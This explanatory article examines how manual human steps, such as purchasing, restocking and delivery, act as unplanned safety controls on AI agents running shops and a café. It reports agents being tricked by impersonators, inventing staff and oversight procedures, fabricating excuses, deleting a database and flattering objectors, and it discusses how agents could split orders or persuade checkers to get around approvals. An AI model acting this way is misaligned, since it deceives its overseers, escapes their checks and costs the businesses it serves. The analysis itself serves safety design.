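# Manual steps as unplanned safety controls on AI agents

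## How an AI agent's decisions become physical events

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card. Since 2025 a few companies have let agents run small businesses, starting with office vending machines and later including a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents choose the stock and staff, set the prices and order the goods. They cannot act physically, so people still carry the boxes, fill the shelves, pour the coffee and sign the lease.

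A manual step is a part of a process that a person must carry out. Most manual steps in these businesses exist for practical reasons, but they can also act as unplanned safety controls. A person who has to carry a box or press a button may notice that an order makes no sense, or may be too slow for a bad plan to get far. How reliably a manual step provides this protection, and what protection is lost when software or a robot takes it over, depends on where the step falls between the model's written output and the movement of a physical object.

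### Text, tools and APIs

The core of an agent is a language model, a program that reads text and produces more text. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, a founder of Andon Labs, the start-up that built the shop and the café, remarks that most people think of AIs as "just chatbots" and so cannot see how they could take over the world. Their doubt is reasonable for a model that can only write text, since writing "order forty cans of cola" does not by itself move any cans.

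An ordinary program around the model, called the scaffolding, turns the model's text into action. It gives the model a list of tools, which are operations such as searching the web, sending an email, or saving a note. The model requests an operation by writing the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. The scaffolding finds these requests in the model's output, carries them out, and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes again and may make another request. An agent is this loop running for hours or months on one task.

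Many tools work through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send instructions to another without a person in between. If a shop's checkout has an API, a line of model output can change what the next customer pays. Other tools need a person to act. If the model emails a request for more cola, someone has to read it and move the crate. The model sends and receives text in both cases, but software carries out any instruction that fits the format, whereas a person can be confused by it, too busy, or unwilling.

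### One order in Project Vend

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested such an agent with Andon Labs in 2025. For about a month, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a little refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) includes part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything else. According to the prompt, the agent owned a vending machine, had a starting balance, was supposed to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. The prompt also listed separate addresses for the machine and the main inventory.

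Anthropic told the agent that it was digital but that people at Andon Labs could do physical jobs for it, "like restocking or inspecting the machine". They charged by the hour for labour and answered questions for free. The agent could request labour through an email tool, which was built for the experiment and could not send real messages. Its requests went to Andon Labs employees, who came to the office from time to time and restocked the shop.

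One Anthropic employee asked whether the shop could stock Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. Anthropic does not record whether a carton reached the shelf, but the shop's set-up determined the route it would have taken. The chain started with a person, who sent the request over Slack, the workplace chat service that connected the agent with its customers.

The agent handled search and pricing alone, using tools that connected it to other software. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods with its web search tool. Its pricing tool acted directly on the checkout system, and the agent once used it to raise the price of Sumo Citrus, a popular fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95. A wrong price would have gone straight to the checkout iPad.

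Buying the milk does not technically require a person. Online shops sell to anyone who can fill in a form and enter a card number, and an agent with a browser can do both. But this agent ordered by writing to wholesalers through the same email tool, and the wholesaler was actually Andon Labs, which nobody had made clear to the agent. A person therefore had to act before any order became a real purchase. When Anthropic gave Claudius a browser for a second phase later that year, it still withheld a payment interface. According to the December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company wanted the agent always to check with a human before buying anything.

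After somebody pays for the milk, a supplier packs it, a carrier drives it across town, and someone at the destination takes it in. These people do not work for the agent and probably would not know that an agent had placed the order. They are involved because few machines can load a van, drive it through a city and find the right door, and because a human driver does all of that at a price customers already accept.

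Unpacking and stocking fell to Andon Labs. An office refrigerator offers no command that puts a carton on its shelf. A robot able to open a box, pick out the cartons and fit about ten of them into each slot would cost far more than the few hours of labour it saved. The agent could decide what to restock and when, and it could spend part of its balance on the visit, but the carton moved only when somebody turned up. (Claudius did once promise to deliver goods in person, in a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees had to point out the difficulty.)

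The customer carries out the handover by opening the refrigerator, taking the carton and paying. No clerk watches, because self-service removed the shopkeeper from this step long before anyone put a language model in charge of the stock.

### Andon Labs and its later deployments

Andon Labs began in 2023 under the name Vectorview. According to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, Lukas Petersson, now chief executive, founded it with Emil Fröberg, and Axel Backlund, now chief technology officer, became a co-founder later. Its main customers are AI laboratories that want to know how well their models work on their own. Its Vending-Bench test puts a model in charge of a simulated vending business, where code puts the stock on the shelf. To run real machines, the company had to find someone to move the stock by hand.

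By 28 August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI firms and other companies in the industry, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes how agents and staff divided the work. Agents made all the business decisions, including what to stock, how much to charge and which supplier to use. Staff helped with ordering and restocking, for a fee, when an agent asked. They also paid refunds by hand and carried out the final purchasing step themselves. By December, Project Vend had expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London, where Anthropic employees did the restocking. Anthropic had also given reporters in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom an installation to try to break.

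The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, which opened in April 2026, depended on people in a way that a vending machine hardly does, because an AI system has no legal standing to be party to a lease. Andon Labs therefore signed a three-year lease and then let an agent named Luna use the space as it liked, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. In Stockholm, the company also signed before an agent named Mona took over, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Luna advertised the San Francisco jobs, interviewed the applicants and chose two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

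Luna decides what the shop sells and for how much, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), while attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The agent watches the room through still images from security cameras. It also found a painter through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, according to The Rundown AI's *What happens when AI runs a retail store*. A person still does the painting, but the agent no longer has to ask its own makers to send someone, as it did with the office refrigerator.

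The handover has also changed in an odd way, with the software doing a job that a clerk is present and able to do. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes at length an SFGate reporter who wanted a soda but could not buy it from the clerk at the counter. The clerk pointed to a telephone receiver. The reporter told Luna, the store's AI agent, what the drink was, Luna entered the sale, and the reporter tapped to pay.

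It is less clear whether a person must approve Luna's purchases. Luna has a corporate credit card. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's own site in the agent's voice, Luna lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that it approved without a human signing off first, and describes turning to a "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain. The SFGate reporter, however, wrote that Luna still needs people to rubber-stamp its decisions. Neither account is conclusive, because agents in earlier Andon Labs deployments invented facts about their own procedures, and the reporter gives no example of a decision that waited for approval. The card at least makes unapproved purchases possible, which they were not in Project Vend.

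The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with an agent, Mona, that ran on a Google Gemini model. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet connection, obtained permits for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff on LinkedIn. People did the catering and took their instructions over Slack. An agent can thus already do much of the office work, including obtaining permits, while people still do the physical work. "There's no API for a coffee maker," Petersson joked at a conference in June, "so far that we found." Networked coffee machines do exist, but they don't wipe the counter or carry cups to tables.

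In September 2026 Andon Labs opened the platform behind these businesses to outsiders as Pion, a research preview with a waiting list. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, an article for the Russian technology site iXBT, a human sets the strategy and a lead agent called Andonos assigns tasks to other models that have access to a terminal, email, a telephone, a browser and bank accounts.

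Andon Labs' newest trial on Pion, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, no longer allowed human help. Three models each started five online businesses on 30 November 2026. Each business received $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules required delivery within 24 hours, which favours products that can be sent as files. All fifteen businesses lost money, but they show that an agent can go from an idea to a sale without human help, provided that it sells such a product.

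| Date | Deployment | What people do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 28 August 2025 | Seven vending machines in company offices | Final purchase, refunds, restocking | Andon Labs |
| By December 2025 | Machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom | Reporters act as customers and testers | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Andon Market, San Francisco (agent: Luna) | Sign the lease, greet customers, restock | Blooloop; Axios |
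| Mid-April 2026 | Café in Stockholm (agent: Mona) | Sign the lease, prepare and serve | PYMNTS; Landymore |
| September 2026 | Pion, the platform, opens to outside users | Set the strategy; the rest depends on the business | Slashdot; Darth Sahara |
| 30 November 2026 | Fifteen online businesses on Pion | No help allowed during the 77-hour run | Faisal |

Andon Labs calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" in its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator. But in its safety report, the company planned to keep a person checking high-stakes actions until its models and controls could withstand attempts to trick them. The driver, the barista and the employee who fills the refrigerator have jobs other than checking, but an agent's order cannot become a physical event without them. Which of these workers also serve as safety checks?

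## When a practical step counts as a safety control

A worker can prevent some kinds of harm but not others. In one of the vending-machine deployments that Andon Labs described in August 2025, the agent could identify people on Slack only by name, so it couldn't distinguish two people with the same name. Some users noticed this, made a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee, and persuaded the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody ordered the laptops, because a person still had to make the final purchase.

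The purchase step probably saved the business a good deal of money, though it is not obvious that anyone had put it there for that purpose. An incidental control is a step that exists for another reason but in fact makes a particular harm less likely or less severe. More exactly, it meets three conditions:

1. The step exists for some reason other than preventing that harm.
2. The agent's routes to that harm pass through the step.
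3. If somebody removed the step and changed nothing else, the harm would become more likely or more severe.

Removing a step means letting software or a machine do the same job as soon as the agent asks for it. If it meant leaving the job undone, every step would count as a safety control, since a shop that buys nothing can't make a bad purchase. In the MacBook case, software that placed every order the agent had agreed to would have bought as many of the laptops as the balance covered.

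### Cases that fail one of the conditions

A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked an Andon Labs agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent, which ran a small vending business, wrote to MIT's computer science laboratory to ask about licensing its research. The email failed a human review, so MIT never received it. The review was on the email's only route out, and without it the email would have been sent. But people rarely review outgoing mail except to catch messages that shouldn't be sent, so the review was a designed control, a step that somebody puts in place to prevent a particular harm. If the definition of an incidental control included such reviews, it would also include every safety valve and approval form, and would no longer distinguish the steps that somebody might remove without knowing that they prevent anything.

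A lucky intervention can also look like a safety control. During the second phase of Project Vend, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash, a second agent that Anthropic had installed as Claudius's chief executive, were both willing. Cash had already drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans this kind of contract. Cash then cancelled the plan. Without the warning, the agents would probably have gone ahead, but it was not a control, because nothing required someone who knew the law to review the contract.

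Chemical engineers often build a wall, or dike, around a storage tank to hold a spill, but the dike will eventually overflow unless somebody stops the flow into the tank. Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, warns that a safety analysis cannot assume that a random passer-by will see the liquid and alert the operators in time. For the same reason, an analysis cannot count on an employee who happens to know about onions.

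The purchase step fails the same condition when the harm is different. During a "happy hour" promotion, an Andon Labs agent sold a customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000. Nobody had to buy, carry or sign anything, because the credit was only an entry in the shop's records. A person would have become involved later, when the customer tried to spend the credit on goods, but by then the shop would already have owed him the money. (After someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent cancelled the orders placed under it.) Whether a manual step is a safety control therefore depends on the harm in question. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, makes the same point about chemical plants, where a safeguard may count as protection against one hazard but not another.

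A manual step can also lie on every route to a harm without making that harm less likely. One reporter stocked the vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, so everything on sale passed through her hands. In her account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, she loaded chips, soda, candy and "whatever weird items showed up". A robot that loaded whatever showed up would have put the same things on sale, so on her description the stocking gave no protection against unsuitable goods. She might still have refused something dangerous. Whether a person would prevent a harm that an automated step would allow is the hardest condition to verify, because nobody ran the automated version for comparison.

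### Delays and missing abilities

Slowness alone does not make a step a safety control. Andon Labs staff paid refunds by hand, and customers once had to wait because staff did not respond for some time. As far as Andon Labs reports, the delay prevented no harm and only kept customers from their money. Paying by hand might well be a control against unwarranted refunds if staff checked each claim first. Andon Labs describes no refund that its staff refused, so there is no evidence either way.

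A missing ability is a different case. When an Anthropic employee reported that people were taking goods from the refrigerator without paying, Claudius proposed to message the thieves and demand the money. It did not know who they were and had no way of finding out. Nobody was falsely accused because Claudius could not do what it proposed, but no step in the process had prevented a false accusation. An agent that watches the room through cameras, as Luna does in San Francisco, might come closer to identifying a thief.

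The distinction matters because a limit on the agent's ability disappears when the operator installs a better model or adds a tool, often without anyone thinking about safety. A manual step stays in place until somebody changes the process, however capable the model becomes. An operator that confuses the two will expect too much protection from a weak agent's failures and will lose that protection at the next upgrade.

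Operators can also limit an agent on purpose so that a decision has to go through a person. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that Claudius would always check with a human before buying. Because Claudius could not pay, a human had to make the purchase for every order. Anthropic states this aim, so the purchase step in that phase was a designed control.

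### Was the purchase step in the MacBook case deliberate?

Andon Labs' own purchase step is harder to classify, because the company does not explain why it first put a person there. Its safety report mentions ordering together with restocking, as paid help for the agent, which sounds more like a service than a review. The company also describes its oversight methods: staff read Slack messages, other models scan for misbehaviour as it happens, a reasoning model goes through the logs afterwards, and each agent is prompted daily to reflect on its goals. The purchase step is not among these methods, but this proves little, because the review that stopped the MIT email is missing too.

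The experiment's premise does not settle the question either. Lichtenberg describes it as letting an agent run a business with no human input, and using a human purchaser departed from that. Andon Labs may have done so because automating a supplier's checkout was too much trouble, because it did not trust the agent with a card, or for both reasons.

The best evidence that the step was a deliberate control is the company's wording. Andon Labs writes that the final purchase still requires "a human in the loop," the usual phrase for human oversight of an automated system. But it wrote this after the impostors had tried their trick and the step had proved useful, and people tend to describe a lucky arrangement in terms of its benefits. The word "still" also suggests that the company expected the arrangement to end.

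Anthropic also uses the word "still" when it says it did not give Claudius the payment interface in the second phase. In the first phase the agent had no browser and ordered by email, and Anthropic gave no safety reason for that. So even this clear example of a designed control may have begun as a practical gap. Nobody had to decide whether the agent should pay by itself until it had a browser and could have done so.

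The purchase step's status is clearer after the MacBook incident, because Andon Labs then planned to keep a person checking high-stakes actions. If the step had been incidental until then, this plan made it an adopted control, meaning an incidental control that someone has recognised and now keeps on purpose for safety. If staff had originally added the step to catch foolish purchases of any kind, it had been a designed control all along, and the false Slack profile was just another way of causing one. The published evidence fits either history, though a practical origin seems somewhat more likely, given how the company describes its help with ordering.

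Records from before the incident would show whether the purchasing step was a safety control. The most useful would be the purchaser's instructions. The step was a check if the purchaser was told to compare an item's cost with the agent's selling price, but not if they were only told to buy what was on the list. Earlier refusals to buy would also be evidence of a check, particularly if the purchaser had the authority to refuse.

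Another clue is what the operator did once it could easily remove the step. In the first version of the *Wall Street Journal* machine, the reporter had to approve each purchase. In the second, the agent could place individual orders of up to $80 by itself. A threshold set by value suggests that somebody had thought about how much a bad order could cost. If the approval had only been a chore, the operator would have had little reason to keep it for expensive orders.

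An agent's own explanation is not evidence that a step is a safety control, because a language model can produce a plausible safety reason for almost any step, whether or not anyone ever had that reason. When an Andon Labs staff member asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it used Amazon, the agent described a script that filled a shopping cart and stopped at the order button. It said a human still had to click the button to keep card use "under Finance oversight". The agent had no such script, but it repeated the claim through several rounds of questions and supplied a name and a list of inputs for the tool.

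### Why an unrecognised control earns no credit

Chemical companies had to sort their own safeguards in a similar way. In the 1990s, project teams argued about how many layers of protection a plant needed, and sometimes the loudest or most persistent person won. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), set out a method that several companies had developed to replace these arguments. An analyst traces one cause to one harmful consequence, lists whatever might interrupt the sequence, and decides which items to credit with reducing the risk. The handbook's rules for this decision cover effectiveness, independence and auditability.

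Whether a practical step counts as a safety control depends mostly on whether the term means a safeguard or an independent protection layer. The CCPS glossary defines a safeguard as any equipment or human action that interrupts the sequence from a first fault to a harm, or that makes the harm less severe. The purchase step in the MacBook case was a safeguard in this sense, whether or not anyone intended it to be. The requirements for an independent protection layer are stricter. According to AIChE, the engineering institute to which CCPS belongs, it must be able to stop the scenario without being vulnerable to the event that started it or to the actions of the other layers. It must also be designed and managed for seven attributes, including reliability, regular auditing and control over changes.

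An incidental control cannot meet that standard, because nobody can audit a step without knowing that it is a control. Adopting the step as a control makes an audit possible, but the step may still fail it. In the MacBook case, the trouble started with a false profile of an Andon Labs employee. If the person who made the purchases also took instructions over Slack, whoever was behind the profile could have used it to tell that person to go ahead. The trick would then have fooled both the purchaser and the agent, and the purchase step would not have protected against it.

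Dowell, who chaired the committee behind the handbook, adds that a protection layer has to "Detect, Decide, Deflect". A purchaser would need to see the $5 price, recognise that it was absurd, and be able to cancel the order. Someone who receives only a product link and a quantity cannot detect the problem, however sensible they are. Dowell also insists that if a layer depends on a human response, everyone who might have to give it needs training, including whoever covers for holidays and sickness. Few shops train the person who clicks "buy" to do this.

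The method also discourages the opposite mistake of treating every step as a safety control. CCPS reports that one company's list of safety-critical equipment had grown over the years on a "better safe than sorry" basis and became significantly shorter once the company applied the analysis.

Unlike a leaking tank, an agent can persuade the person who performs the manual step. It can send the purchaser a confident justification for a bad order, and customers who have deceived the agent can help it make the case. An agent may also find a new route. If a person must approve orders above $80, an agent trying to buy a large quantity of something can place many small orders, even without any bad intention. A chemical plant's pipes are fixed, so an analysis of its routes remains valid until someone modifies the plant, but each new tool an agent receives can open a route around the manual step.

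### How practical protections disappear unnoticed

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) describes a similar problem in law. A landowner builds a fence to keep people out, but many barriers are only by-products of the state of technology. Surden calls these unplanned barriers latent structural constraints. Court files, for instance, can contain social security numbers and financial details. When the files were on paper, a stranger had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for large bundles and search thousands of pages by hand. This was legal but so laborious that hardly anybody did it on a large scale. Searchable court records on public websites removed that protection without any legislature having voted to remove it.

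Surden argues that policymakers miss such constraints partly because they cannot look them up the way they can look up a law. They also have little reason to find out what is preventing an unwanted behaviour as long as something is. The absence of a rule therefore does not show that anyone decided against one. Likewise, an operator of AI agents may have no policy on large purchases only because a person has always had to make them.

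People can forget even deliberate protections in this way. Fire-resistant insulation slows the heating of a vessel in a fire, so engineers may fit an insulated vessel with a smaller relief valve. Dowell warns that over the years staff can easily forget that the valve's size depends on the insulation, and maintain only the valve. He recommends a note on the plant's drawings. An operator that adopts a purchase step could likewise record which harm it prevents, so that anyone who later wants to automate the step will know.

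Surden also proposes a way to find latent constraints before they disappear, by identifying what a new technology makes easier and asking what the earlier difficulty had prevented. Radio tags on goods, for example, make it easier to identify objects through a closed briefcase, so they threaten the privacy of its contents. A payment protocol for agents makes it easier to buy without a person, so an operator should look for the harms that human purchasers have been preventing. Some of these constraints will be no loss. Surden acknowledges that they are crude, and the paper files that frustrated identity thieves presumably frustrated honest researchers too.

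Surden's account of how constraints work fits manual steps less well. People who wanted information from paper files had to do the searching themselves, which could put them off. An agent does not get bored waiting for a delivery, and the work its orders create falls on someone else. Surden also regards structural constraints as hard to violate. He contrasts a speed limit, which any driver can break, with a car whose computer prevents it from exceeding 100 miles per hour. A purchase step resembles the car's computer in that no laptop ships until a person clicks. But whether that person clicks depends on their attention, instructions and trust, all of which a convincing story can affect.

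Agents are an easier case than court records in one respect. Court records lost their obscurity through the actions of many courts and technology companies, none of which was in charge of the change. A manual step usually ends because one operator decides to give its agent a payment card or access to an API, so that operator can be asked what purpose the step served.

### Putting a delay back on purpose

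When a useful obstacle disappears, designers can build another. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects cases in which they did. The stock exchange IEX sends all its trading messages through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds, so that very fast traders cannot jump in ahead of other people's orders. An iPhone makes its user wait one minute after the fifth wrong passcode and an hour after the ninth. In each case, the designers accept a less efficient solution to a basic problem, such as executing trades, in order to solve a harder version of it, such as executing trades fairly. Success at the harder version depends on human values or judgment.

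Ohm and Frankle present this as a continuation of Surden's work. Where a technology has removed an obstacle that protected people, regulators could impose an artificial one of about the right size. They suggest, for instance, that a face-recognition service could be required to wait four minutes before it names a stranger, an idea they call "a server on Mars". A predator who photographed a child in the street would get the name too late to use it. A regulator worried about longer encounters could choose a longer delay.

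Most manual steps fall outside their definition, which excludes systems that are not digital and systems that only slow a computer to human speed, such as a racing game that a person has to be able to play. An agent that waits for a barista is likewise slowed to human speed. Nobody can adjust the barista's speed as they would a timer, and it depends on the queue, the hour and how many colleagues are off sick.

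The withheld payment interface in Project Vend comes much closer to being a safety control. The agent had to buy stock, and the harder problem was to buy only stock that a sensible person would approve. Anthropic could have given the agent a way to pay, which would have been faster, but chose not to. The $80 threshold in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom shows that an operator can also adjust a purchase step by choosing which orders must wait for a person. A step adopted as a control can therefore become more precise than the practical obstacle it started as.

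However, delay alone does less against a bad order than against a fast trader. A delay of 350 microseconds can be enough to stop a trader from jumping ahead of someone else's trade, because that works only at great speed. Delaying the sale of a $5 MacBook from Monday to Thursday doesn't reduce the loss unless somebody looks at the order in the meantime.

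## What a manual step does to an agent's mistake

A manual step can reduce the harm from an agent's mistake in six ways. It can delay the action, limit how many actions go through, let somebody see the object, give somebody the chance to refuse, expose a false claim, or leave a named person responsible. Few steps do all six. For example, a courier who takes three days to deliver a sealed box delays a bad order without inspecting it, and the clerk who signs for the box takes responsibility for it without knowing what is inside.

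### The Happy Hour orders

The benefit of delay is easiest to see in a 2025 "Happy Hour" that one of Andon Labs' vending agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held to increase sales. The agent offered everything for $1, including special orders for items the shop would first need to buy. When a customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup, was on the menu, the agent said yes and added it to his order. With three tungsten cubes and a "premium bundle", the order came to $14.

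The sale of $50,000 in store credit for $1,000 came from the same promotion. A customer named Mark saw nothing in stock that he wanted, so the agent suggested he buy $50 of credit for $1. Ben then asked for a thousand of these credits. The agent at first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing, but it raised the credit to $50,000 when Ben asked it to "do the math correctly".

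When somebody questioned whether the promotion was viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent message estimating that the goods it had sold cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It asked whether to revise "pending" orders, and eventually cancelled them.

Cancelling was probably enough because nobody had yet bought or delivered the special orders. A shop that had already bought a promised truck would have to resell it, probably at a loss, as well as disappoint the customer. This is an inference, because Andon Labs does not credit the manual step or record how long the orders had been waiting or whether anyone was about to place them. It presents the episode as an example of terrible business judgment and of how a reminder about profit can bring an agent back to its task.

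The manual step also saved far less than $493,345. The agent put its balance at about $1,001, so software that paid from that account could not have bought a truck. Even the $1,001 is doubtful, because the agent counted Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection" after letting him pay with credit. Purchasing software would probably have spent whatever money there was on cheaper items, such as the cubes, and then run out. The human purchaser prevented that loss, but the small balance alone would have prevented the largest orders. If the agent had been using a company credit card instead, much more would have depended on the purchaser.

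Stock already in the machine had no such protection. A customer could take it for $1 without waiting for anyone to buy or deliver it.

### How much a delay is worth

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly somebody notices the mistake. Suppose that people discover errors at a constant rate, so that an error nobody has noticed yet is as likely to come to light in the next hour as in any other. If discovery takes an average time t, the chance that an error remains unnoticed after a further time T is e^(−T/t), where e is about 2.718. When a manual step adds a delay of T, the share of errors that people notice during the delay is therefore:

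share noticed in time = 1 − e^(−T/t)

In an invented example, a shop's staff need 24 hours on average to notice a bad order, and the person who places the orders gets to each one after 48 hours. T/t is then 2, and the staff notice about 86% of bad orders in time. If software places each order after one minute, they notice fewer than one in a thousand. Adding another 48 hours to the original delay raises the share by only 12 percentage points, to 98%.

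The same delay catches fewer mistakes when people take longer to notice them. In August 2025, Andon Labs could still monitor almost every customer interaction by hand because its network was small. If the staff of the invented shop had to watch many more machines and needed 96 hours on average to notice a bad order, a 48-hour delay would catch 39% of bad orders, less than half the earlier share, even though nobody had changed the purchase step.

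In practice, the rate at which people discover errors varies. Few people check a shop's orders at three on a Sunday morning, so a delay over a weekend may help less than one working afternoon. Some errors are also hard to notice before the goods arrive. Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. If none of the baristas knew about the order, they would have discovered the mistake only when the eggs arrived, even if delivery had been slower.

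Noticing an error also doesn't help if no one can stop the action. A Claude-powered coding agent at the car-rental software company PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. The founder, Jeremy Crane, was monitoring the agent at the time but could not stop it.

An agent can also shorten a delay by choosing a faster supplier. PYMNTS reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadlines five times and then placed emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. A barista had to come in on his day off to receive one delivery at 5 a.m. An operator that relies on the wholesaler's slow delivery would have to check how quickly every other supplier delivers.

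### Limits on quantity

A person can place or carry only so many orders in a day. This limit matters most when an agent repeats a mistake. Suppose the purchaser in the invented shop can place 20 orders a day, and staff take 24 hours on average to notice a repeated fault. About 20 bad orders would get through before staff noticed, compared with 1,440 if software placed one order a minute.

Project Vend had several limits of this kind. The system prompt told the agent, Claudius, that a slot in the machine held about ten products and the main inventory about 30 of each, and that it should not order much more than that. Even if Claudius ignored this instruction, the storage space would still limit how much it could stock. The hourly fee for labour also gave it a reason not to request too many visits.

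These limits did not prevent the shop's steepest loss, which according to Anthropic came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes that it was going to sell for less than it had paid. Shelf space limits how many items a shop can hold, regardless of their price, and a tungsten cube takes up very little of it.

Suppliers' limits are often far too high to protect a small customer. Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. A company that supplies many cafés can easily handle ten orders from one of them. A limit on the number of orders also doesn't restrict their size, and Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves.

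The café has provided little evidence about how throughput limits work when demand is high, because it is seldom busy. It records fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

### Seeing the object and refusing it

A person who handles the goods may notice a mistake that is no longer in the agent's context. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's surplus purchases on its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona "completely forgets" it, she told the Associated Press, as Landymore reports. A barista can still see that the storeroom is full of napkins, even without the order history.

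Looking at the object is much less useful for catching a bad price. A MacBook that an agent has sold for $5 looks like any other MacBook, and a courier sees only the box. People may also see the object too late to prevent its purchase, as happened with the eggs, but they can still prevent what would have happened next. When the baristas said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the café's high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode.

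A person who notices a problem can sometimes refuse to go on. Refusal is stronger than delay because it stops the action even if nobody else finds out about the mistake. But workers might not refuse, and their position can make refusing risky. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI manager, dismissed a worker at the San Francisco shop who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna did so only after somebody reminded it of a policy it had written and then forgotten.

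Lateness is an ordinary reason for dismissal, and there is no sign that this worker had refused an instruction. Still, the remaining staff now know that the agent whose orders they might question can also dismiss them. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs promised when the shop opened that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone, but added "For now". The reminder about the policy suggests that Luna did not act entirely alone. But an employee deciding whether to refuse an order would need to know in advance that a human would take their side.

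An agent can also respond to a refusal by looking for someone more willing. During Project Vend, Claudius said it had discussed restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs. When a real employee told it that no such person existed, it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Claudius had few alternatives in an office experiment, but Luna, which has already hired a painter online, could offer the same job to many people until one accepted.

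### False claims and the delivery in a blazer

After inventing the conversation with Sarah on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius made stranger claims. Overnight, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign its contract with Andon Labs. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

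A promise to deliver something in person can be checked, because someone is expecting the delivery. If everyone had believed Claudius, the customers would have discovered the truth when no one in a blazer turned up. Anthropic employees exposed the claim sooner by questioning it and pointing out that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything.

The questions did more to inform the employees than to correct the agent. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described an invented meeting in which it learned from that team that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this false explanation to the employees and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know exactly what started the episode.

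The claim was also unusually easy to question, because a missed delivery is hard to explain away when the customer can see that there is no parcel. When an error is more plausible, the person questioning it may lose the argument. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals from Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model used techniques such as flattery to persuade them.

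Automated delivery would remove part of this test. If Claudius could have booked a courier, the goods might have arrived on time, and customers would have had no reason to suspect that the agent thought it was a person. A manual delivery lets customers check only what they can see on arrival, so it could not have disproved Claudius's claim to have already visited Evergreen Terrace.

### A named person

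Many practical steps, such as signing a lease or a delivery note, attach a name to an action. Other people then know whom to approach if something goes wrong, and the signer has a reason to be careful. RNZ (2026) compares the name to a journalist's by-line or a driver's number plate.

TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* reports that Emrah Karakaya of Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology has asked who would be responsible if something went wrong at the café. Andon Labs is fairly clearly responsible for the lease and the wages, but responsibility for decisions that an agent makes alone is less clear. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that if the San Francisco shop fails, "it's my failure". This does little for a supplier or customer who has lost money, because Luna cannot compensate them with its own money.

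A company may have to pay for a mistake even if no employee made it. A Canadian tribunal awarded compensation to a traveller who had been misinformed by an Air Canada chatbot. But the traveller could show that the information had come from Air Canada. A person who receives a message from an invented employee of an unknown company may have nobody to claim compensation from.

Agents have claimed that their work was checked by people who did not exist. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs asked a vending agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b who made sure that its prices were fair. The agent described a pricing team with a compliance officer and three other members. When he asked for their names, it reasoned that it should not fabricate real ones, and then supplied four.

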